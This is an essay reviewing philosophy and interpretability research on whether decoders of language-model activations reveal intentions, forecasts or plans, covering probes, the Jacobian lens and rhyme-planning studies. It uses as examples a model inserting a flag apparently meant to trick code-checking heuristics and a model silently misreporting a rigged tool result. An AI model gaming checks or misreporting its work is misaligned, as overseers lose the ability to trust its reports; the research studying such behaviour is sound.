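Chalmers says that philosophers mostly appeal to two kinds of principle to work out what a state represents: information principles, which concern what the state correlates with, and use principles, which concern the further processing and behaviour it drives. A state can count as a representation of anticipated output on the basis of information alone, but it counts as a plan or a goal only if it also influences later processing or behaviour.

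Researchers have successfully combined the two for something like belief. They trained a network on moves from the board game Othello, then fitted probes to detect from its activations what was on each square, such as a black tile on e4. When they changed the activations to correspond to a white tile there, the network made moves that suited the altered board. But the researchers knew where the tiles were, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing to goals without comparable information.

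A model may also use a representation in some contexts but not others. In another experiment he describes, researchers edited a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like a changed belief, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. A decoded aim could be just as limited, so steering against it might remove the flag without changing anything else the aim should govern.

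On many theories of content, a state's meaning also depends on the system's surroundings and history. Two models with identical activations at the flag might differ in what those activations are about if only one had been trained with automated graders. Chalmers would either give the interpreter the relevant facts about the environment or accept a less specific description, perhaps "whatever assesses this script" instead of "the grader".

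### Intentions in behaviour and intentions behind it

Some philosophers think there is nothing more to having an intention than behaving in a way that the intention helps explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view interpretationism and trace it to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. They define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them.

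Language models seem able to invent a name for something they have just made up and go on using it for that thing. A model that only passed on what people had written, as a library does, couldn't do this, because every name in its output would get its reference from some earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald find the ability easier to explain if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, and they conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should count it as evidence that models have them. Their argument bears on whether models have intentions at all, but doesn't identify the intention behind a particular line of code.

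For an interpretationist, a decoded intention most naturally refers to a goal or a persona disposition, since these explain patterns across many situations. The ground truth is the best explanation of the whole pattern, so the word "trick" can be correct even if there is no "trick" in the activations at the flag. A goal in this sense doesn't need the inner representation that the definition of a represented goal requires. A decoder could still be useful as a quick guess at what longer observation would show. How much weight its output deserves depends on what evidence the interpreter may use. Davidson, as Chalmers recounts, restricted the interpreter to behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person, which for a model would include the activations.

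The standard objection uses a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, now known as Blockhead. It behaves like an intelligent adult by looking up sensible replies that a large team has written for everything anyone might say to it. According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, philosophers generally agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent, because the inner process matters too. They argue that language models are more than Blockheads, since they can blend patterns from their training into new text. Still, a stored reply containing the macro flag would fit the "trick" explanation as well as a reasoned reply would. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, likewise objects that the view attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

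One way round this is to keep the interpretationist's definition without claiming that it captures real belief or desire. Chalmers does this with the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". As Congdon explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a quasi-belief is stipulated to be exactly what the interpretationist calls a belief. This lets people discuss what a model is trying to do without first settling whether it has a mind. It also avoids sceptical objections such as the one in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intention that meaning requires.

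Who has the quasi-desire remains an open question. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the thing a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not as the model itself. If he is right, testing the assistant's character across a thousand conversations measures a tendency that a thousand such entities share.

Representational accounts require an inner state that carries the intention's content and helps to produce the action, as well as a good explanation of behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish a representation's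 vehicle, the pattern of activity inside the system, from its content, what that pattern stands for; a decoder takes the vehicle as input and outputs a description of the content.

The usual method, according to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), is to list an attitude's characteristic features and check whether a candidate state has them. For intention, the paper cites a list of five features that Iwan Williams drew from Bratman and others. An intention functions to make the world match its content. It can concern distant outcomes, and its content can be abstract enough for several different actions to satisfy it. It also involves commitment, including some resistance to reconsideration, and plays the role in planning that Bratman described. Williams compared this list with two kinds of state that researchers have found in language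 models: representations of a task that a model picks up from examples in its prompt, and features that directly raise the probability of particular words. He argued that these states have some of the five features but not all.

This approach favours current plans and represented goals as what a decoded intention is about, and it establishes ground truth by changing the model's internal state and observing what the model does next. That standard is stricter, but it doesn't always show which attitude the model has, such as a belief or an intention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a decoded description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", steered the model with the difference, and found that its outputs changed, which they took as evidence of an underlying belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering would have the same effect on a representation of the task instructions,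 or on a mere disposition towards certain outputs.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake and belief mostly doesn't, so telling them apart requires observing the system as the stakes change. A probe fitted to one set of labelled sentences can't distinguish them. The same seems true of goals. A state that represents passing the check counts as a goal because of what it does when the route or the reward changes. So even someone who thinks intentions are inner states needs evidence from behaviour in several situations.

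### Intentions as outcomes that a choice depends on

Ward and colleagues use this kind of variation to define the intention *with which* an agent acts, its purpose in Anscombe's sense. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent once that alternative was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

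The definition separates aims from foreseen side effects. In the main example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To use invented numbers, if the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 30, burning it leaves him 70 better off, while doing nothing gains him 0. If he were guaranteed the payout whatever he did, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 70, so he intended to get the money. If instead the car were certain to be destroyed whatever he did, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

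In simplified notation, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $\hat\pi$ an alternative policy, $U$ the agent's utility and $Y$ a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set would do. The left side is how well the agent expects to do with its own policy. The right side is how well it would do with the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ were held at the values its own policy would have given them. The ban on larger sets than necessary keeps side effects such as the wrecked car out of $Y$. The full definition also restricts the guarantee to the circumstances in which the agent's choice made the difference.

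What an agent intends depends on what it believes about the world. Ward and colleagues borrow the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he believed they were two different people.

A model's picture of the world is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the agent does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every such intervention and abandons a policy only for a strictly better one. Language models meet these conditions at best approximately.

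In the test on GPT-4, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, the behavioural definition implies that it had intended the user to seek help. In the breakfast conversation, it stopped hinting once the user said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple".

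This definition fits a represented goal best of the four referents. It also extends to plans, because any step the agent takes as a means to its goal counts as intended. The ground truth is how the agent's choice changes when someone fixes the outcome. The behavioural version doesn't require a representation, so a thermostat would meet it by switching off its heater when the room is certain to stay warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

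The test for the macro flag would be to guarantee that the script passes whatever it contains, and see whether the model still writes the flag. But a researcher would probably have to state the guarantee in the prompt, which could change the model's behaviour for another reason. GPT-4, for example, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations: the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Telling a model that its script will pass regardless could similarly draw its attention to the ban on macros. If it then left out the flag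 to obey the ban, the result would look the same as if it had lost its motive to deceive.

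## Checking a description against the coming output

Anticipated output is the easiest of the four meanings of "intent" to check, because the model eventually produces the text. If a description implies that the model is about to refuse a request, researchers can let it continue and see whether it does. But a model can continue in different ways from the same point, and a correct prediction can come from something other than an intention.

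### How one activation can predict later text

A language model outputs one token at a time, but its activations also contain information about later tokens, because the next token sometimes depends on them. To choose between "a" and "an", for example, a model needs some information about the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that late-layer activations at the point of this choice contain a forecast of that word.

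Another reason is that attention lets later positions use whatever earlier ones have computed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves much of its stored information about him before the text shows which fact the sentence will need. The activation there contains "basketball", which the model writes several tokens later, and "Chicago", which it never writes.

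In an early test, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict the tokens two or more positions ahead from single activations in the model GPT-J-6B. At some layers, its predictions matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time.

### Predicting properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They saved activations after a model had read a prompt but before it had written anything, then trained small neural-network probes to predict six properties of the response. These included its length in tokens, the number of steps in a maths solution, which animal a story would introduce, and which option the model would pick after first explaining its reasoning. The probes also predicted whether the model's answer to a hard question would be correct and whether its stance on a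 factual statement would match the truth. The researchers excluded responses that revealed the animal or the option at the start.

The experiment covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The baseline for the classification tasks was chance, which with balanced classes is 25% for four animals, 20% for five options and 50% for the two tasks about truth. The probes beat chance on all of these, and their predictions of length and step count correlated with the real values, more strongly in the fine-tuned models. Performance fell on prompts from a different dataset but stayed above chance. The probes also predicted response length much better than the models did when prompted to estimate it themselves. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the fine-tuned models' estimates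 were only slightly better.

However, a predictor that saw only the prompt might also beat chance, so these results don't show how much information the activations add to the prompt. For example, a model is likely to give a long answer to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" and wrong answers to obscure medical questions.

Dong and colleagues use "planning" to mean only that a probe can predict the property, and they leave open whether the representations influence what the model writes. Probe accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that models outline first, then write locally, then finalise. But the probes' training examples came from the start of responses and from shortly before the revealing words, which might also explain the dip.

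### Scoring against many continuations

Each label in that study came from one response, in which the model always chose its most probable next token. In normal use, random sampling can make the outcome vary a lot between responses to the same prompt. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt to a model ten times and recorded behaviours such as refusing a request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others. For those prompts, whether an activation is labelled "refuses" or "complies" from a single response depends partly on chance.

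Repeated runs avoid this problem, but they have to start from the point in the text where the activation was taken, because the words the model has already written affect what it writes next. In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, the model complied in 70% of continuations after a first sentence that began with "Okay" and in 40% after one that began with "Alright". Each figure comes from only ten continuations, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

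Suppose, to invent a simple case, that a model refuses in 70 of 100 continuations. Someone who sees only the decoder's description gives a probability $p$ that the model will refuse. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this forecast and what happened, counting a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0:

$$B(p) = 0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = (p-0.7)^2 + 0.21.$$

Lower scores are better. If the model refuses in 70% of continuations, a refusal forecast of 1.0 scores 0.30 on average, while a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21, the best possible average. With only one continuation, however, the forecast of 1.0 would look better seven times out of ten, because it would score 0 whenever the model refused. Averaging over many prompts would correct this, but an investigator looking into one strange session has only one prompt.

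A reader could still score well on one prompt just by knowing how often the model refuses in general. A second prompt, on which the model refuses in 10 of 100 continuations, helps check for this. A reader who ignores the descriptions and always forecasts 0.4, the refusal rate across both prompts, gets an average score of 0.24. Forecasts that match each prompt's refusal rate, 0.7 and 0.1, get 0.15. A decoder's descriptions are informative about refusals to the extent that they move a reader's score from 0.24 towards 0.15.

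Kortukov and colleagues trained probes to predict such probabilities directly. The predictions were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 for refusals, siding with the user and obeying instructions hidden in the data, and by about 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking wealth. These errors were smaller than those from always predicting the average. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probe was right more than 70% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur.

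They also trained probes only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour was already in the text. These probes were much worse at predicting what a model would do while it was still reasoning. So a decoder that recognises written refusals very well could still be poor at predicting them.

Both kinds of probe predict a behaviour that someone chose in advance. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) instead predicts, before the first answer token, how a summary of the answer's activations will vary across many runs.

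### The language-switching case

A verbalizer's descriptions can mention a coming output that nobody thought to ask about. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian also switched to other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the decoded descriptions named each language in five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it. They rarely named other foreign languages, so the decoder wasn't just naming languages at random.

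The model didn't need the word "vodka" in the prompt to answer in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response still in the original language. A model trained on these could learn to infer a user's first language from subtle signs and reply in it.

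This is good evidence that the activations contained information closely tied to the coming language. But all five transcripts ended in a switch, so they can't show how often the descriptions name another language and the model then replies in English. Measuring that would require similar transcripts without a switch, and repeated continuations from a point before each reply.

### The Jacobian lens

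A readout can also contain words that the model is inclined to write but may not write this time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced a decoder that produces such readouts, the Jacobian lens, which returns a ranked list of single tokens and needs no labelled examples.

Imagine changing an activation slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, the shift is proportional to the change, and a table of rates called a Jacobian matrix describes it. This matrix is different for every text. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

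$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{s \ge t}.$$

The angle brackets stand for the average, $L$ for the last layer, and $s$ for position $t$ or any later one.

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

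Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are those that an activation like this one tends to make more likely, now or later, across many contexts. The averaging removes most of what is particular to the current text, so the list doesn't predict how that text will continue.

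In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, and switched to the rest of the word only in the last few. "Orange" would count as an error if scored against the coming output, even though it matches the instruction. The Jacobian lens was worse than two older lenses at predicting the next token, but better at finding intermediate steps that the model needed and never wrote down. Gurnee and colleagues regard the poor prediction as an advantage, which seems fair for a tool meant to expose those steps.

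The words in the list often correspond to something the model uses. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

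But a word in the list can match the coming text and play no part in producing it. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Likewise, "Russian" in the descriptions from the language-switching case might have been a correct forecast even if something else in the model determined the language of the reply.

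Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, asked what the average Jacobian estimates. Let $y$ be the average of the final-layer vectors at the current and later positions. The best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$ has the slope

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

If activations followed a normal distribution, $J_\ell$ would equal $W^*$ exactly, and the lens would be the best linear estimate of the model's average future output. Real activations aren't exactly normal, and the error grows in layers further from the output, which may be why readouts from roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or its close neighbours, so "now or later" often means very soon. The rest involve a few positions with unusually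 wide influence.

The outside reviewer accepts that the lens finds something real but expects many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer and two collaborators reproduced several results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, perhaps because of experimenter error or because the model was weaker. For two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so on that model, swapping the intermediate step "France" might work only because its direction resembles the one for the answer, "Paris".

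Single tokens are also poorly suited to stating an intent. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example where the concept was "black hole" but the lens returned only "black". The paper extends the lens by having the model complete such fragments into phrases, then comparing each phrase with the activation. With the Jacobian lens, this method ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method with a fixed list. It did far better when the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, so much of the difficulty is in generating the phrase. At the macro flag, the Jacobian lens alone might return "trick", but it couldn't show who was tricking whom.

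### Foreseeing an output and intending it

Suppose researchers rerun the macro session 100 times from just before the flag, and the flag appears in 90 of the continuations. "Compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" would both lead a reader to expect the flag, so both would score well. This test can't distinguish the two descriptions because they differ only about the flag's purpose.

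A person can foresee an outcome without aiming at it, as the man at the pump did with the poison. Similarly, the probes that Dong and colleagues trained to predict correctness can indicate from a model's activations that it will get a medical question wrong. That doesn't show that the model is trying to get it wrong, since it may lack the relevant fact. Kortukov and colleagues suggest that the features behind their predictions capture the model's intentions, but the same doubt applies. A forecast of a 70% chance of refusal would be just as accurate if the prompt contained wording that tends to trigger refusals and nothing in the model was aimed at refusing.

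Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a case where the decoder's descriptions seemed to contain both a forecast and an intent. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer supported this. So the activations contained the coming output early on.

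The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. Even an earlier reference to deception would not have shown that the model intended to deceive, since it could have foreseen that its answer would mislead the user about the tool without giving the answer for that reason. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, misleading the user would be a side effect, like the wrecked car, if the model would still have reported 491 when the user was certain to be misled whatever it reported.

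## Checking a description against a plan

A description such as "plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" is a stronger claim than a forecast that the line will end with that word. The description can be false even if the model writes "rabbit", because the model may have chosen the word only when it reached the end of the line.

### Planning and improvisation

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. The paper counts a model as planning only if it does both. The alternative is improvisation, in which the model writes whatever fits at each step and finds the right word only when it reaches that word's position.

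A probe that predicts a later word doesn't establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but the task needs no planning, so they don't accept probes like those of Dong and colleagues as evidence of planning. Their second example meets only the first condition. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin probably didn't shape the words before it.

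The best-known test case is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", a line that a model could produce by improvising or by planning. If it improvised, it would write "His hunger was like a starving" because that makes sense, then pick a word that fits both the hunger and the rhyme. If it planned, it would select "rabbit" at the line break, then write a comparison that could lead to it.

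In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied Haiku with a transcoder, an extra network that represents the computation of a model's MLPs as a large set of "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and ideally each responds to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token ending the first line, before the model had written any of the second. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing the "rabbit" features led to lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before "habit" changed too, because "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit".

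*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the other results. The researchers tried one intervention at each token of the carrot prompt, and it had an effect only at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed those features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

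### Choosing between "a" and "an"

In a simpler case, the planned word affects only the word before it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first. Hanna and Ameisen gave prompts like this to Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. All of them got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose it. Performance on "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and only models with 14 billion or more succeeded consistently. Failure to find the noun doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors, because in a similar task about counting, some of them worked out the right number and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

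In rough outline, features for "accountant" are active in the 14-billion-parameter model by the time it reaches "is". They activate features that promote words beginning with "acc", and these activate features that promote "an". The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero on prompts where a model had succeeded. When the correct article was "an", its probability fell. On prompts where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

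The "accountant" features seem to raise the probability of "an" mostly through other features, such as those for "an". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features again while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker. A strong direct effect could have meant only that the two words often occur together, which wouldn't require planning. They also argue that the model isn't just treating "an accountant" as one long word, because the same mechanism appears before "is 1 dog left", which is a much less likely unit. This evidence seems good enough to call the result planning, though the plan reaches only a word or two ahead.

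Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in much smaller models. For each noun in a pair such as "eye" and "heart", they averaged a model's activations at the question mark over questions that suggest that noun. Adding the difference between the two averages to the activations on a new question shifted the answer towards the other noun. It also shifted the article before the noun in all 23 models they tested, the smallest of which had about 1 billion parameters. This is consistent with the Qwen-3 results, because a small model may adjust the article when researchers strengthen its representation of the noun, yet not represent the noun strongly enough to do so on its own. Boosting had likewise corrected the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models, which had far fewer "accountant"-type features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

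### Rhymes in open models

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 14B came closer to improvising than planning. When the first line ended in "stayed", the model began the second with little sign of how that line would end. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line ending made the model attend back to "stayed". This activated features for the sound "-ayed", which led the model to write "laid".

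Hanna and Ameisen then turned down the sound features at the end of the first line and turned up those for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the larger one. The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme more likely, they removed the last word of each new line and had the model supply it again with the steering still on. The new rhyme appeared about as often after these lines as after lines the model had written for the old rhyme. They conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning. A few features did seem to reflect planning of short phrases. One for "night", for example, was active before the model wrote "in the night".

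*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet, which the model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." A feature counted as a plan only if it promoted a particular later word, and suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next token and at least one token between the two. No feature met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined.

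The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The model had to write a comma after the list's name, then an instruction containing the number 1, Python's index for the second element. Features for "1" were already active before the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the 1, and produced a program that failed its test. They classified 13 of the 60 tasks as planned, 11 as improvised, and 36 as neither. Some cases were ambiguous because the later word was already in the prompt or because the intervention made the output nonsensical.

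Maar and colleagues conclude the opposite about rhyme, that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They computed steering vectors for pairs of rhyme families, such as "-ick" and "-ain", from the average activations at the end of first lines in each family. Steering on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme to the new family in all 23 models. In most models, this worked about as often as the model normally rhymed.

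To test for backward planning, they took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply the final word again. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match. If it still tends to pick a word ending in "-ick", the rest of the line must favour that ending. In every model, the intended rhyme family came up more often than the other families. Lines written under steering favoured their new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured theirs.

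In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where in the text the rhyme is held. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the newline. These probes worked better in larger models, and in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they clearly outperformed probes trained on the first token of the second line. Ma and Rui describe the newline representation only as planning-compatible, because it might contain information about the rhyme that no later computation uses.

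They then used activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with the activation from another. For example, one prompt ends its first line with "fright" and the other with "fear". If the model reads "fright" but rhymes with "fear" after the replacement, the replaced activation carries the rhyme. Ma and Rui call the location of such an activation a causally active planning site. They tested 14 models, each on five pairs of prompts with 20 sampled lines per pair. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced one token's activations in every layer.

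| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7% at the newline. In that model, replacing the last word's activation in a single layer worked well in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, when replacing the newline's activation began to work instead. The newline's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. Five attention heads (units within the attention parts of layers 28 and 30) carried most of the information from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried between the two, 57% of lines switched. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five pairs of prompts.

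Jacopin looked for a plan at the newline in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt stopped at a newline, a word's features were injected there, and the model wrote the whole next line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's ending did not change to rhyme with it. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected "around" and still rhymes with the "about" in the prompt.

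Jacopin's method might have missed features that held a plan, so Jacopin also tried patching, which doesn't require finding features. Jacopin replaced the newline's activations in every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The model then produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The two sets of activations differed, so the newline held some information about the preceding line, but in this model that information had no measurable effect on the rhyme.

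### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the conflict comes from where the researchers intervened. Replacing the activation at "fright" in an early layer is close to replacing the word itself. An improvising model would also rhyme with the new word, because it uses the first line when it reaches the rhyme. So changing the ending by steering or patching at the last word doesn't show that the model had planned one in advance. A plan might form at the last word in later layers, but patching there transfers information about the word itself along with anything the model has computed from it.

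Intervening at the newline is more informative, and the studies largely agree on the results. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found one only in Gemma 3 27B, but they didn't test Gemma 2. Neither Nainani and colleagues nor Jacopin found a planned rhyme in Gemma 2 2B.

Gemma2 9B also provides some of the best evidence of backward planning in an open model. After a first line ending in "brick", it wrote the line quoted above about "enduring every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered the model towards an "-ain" rhyme at the newline, it favoured "enduring sun and rain", so the choice of rhyme affected the words before the rhyme. In four such couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93% of the effect on the first word that differed between the two versions.

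The studies also test backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering when they had the model supply the last word. Both push the model strongly towards particular rhymes, which could hide a small contribution from the wording of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test could detect even a slight contribution. But it may also pick up subject matter, since a poem about a dark forest is more likely to end in "night" whether or not the model planned that word. Their steered lines partly address this problem because the first line then belongs to a different rhyme family, though a vector computed from lines that end in "light" and "night" may carry some of those lines' subject matter.

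The tests also differ in what counts as the thing planned. Nainani and colleagues required a feature that promotes one specific later word. A model that had planned the sound "-ight" but not a word could fail their test and pass Maar and colleagues' test. A decoder's description "plans to rhyme with 'fright'" could therefore be true even if "plans to end on 'night'" were false.

These differences in criteria explain most of the gap between findings of "universal" planning and findings of almost none. They can't explain why Gemma-3-27B has an active site at the newline and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, since Ma and Rui tested both the same way. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because the Llama model is more than twice as large. Some feature of the Gemma models' architecture or training may matter, but nobody has identified it.

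### Turning a decoded rabbit into a mouse

These experiments used features, averages or activations from other prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a plan that a decoder had described. They gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6 and ran their NLA at the newline. The description mentioned comic verse about a rabbit and suggested several endings with "rabbit" or "habit". They edited the description by hand, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor and used the difference as the steering direction. They added this direction only at the newline, in the layer the NLA reads.

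When the steering was strong enough, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result supports the claim that the decoded "rabbit" corresponded to something at the newline that can influence an ending several words later. It's weaker evidence that Opus had planned the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made "mouse" more likely everywhere. The timing counts somewhat against that explanation. In Jacopin's small models, a word injected at the newline appeared immediately, whereas in the successful lines from Opus, "mouse" appeared only at the end. However,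 "mouse" is a less natural way to open a line than "around", which could also explain the difference.

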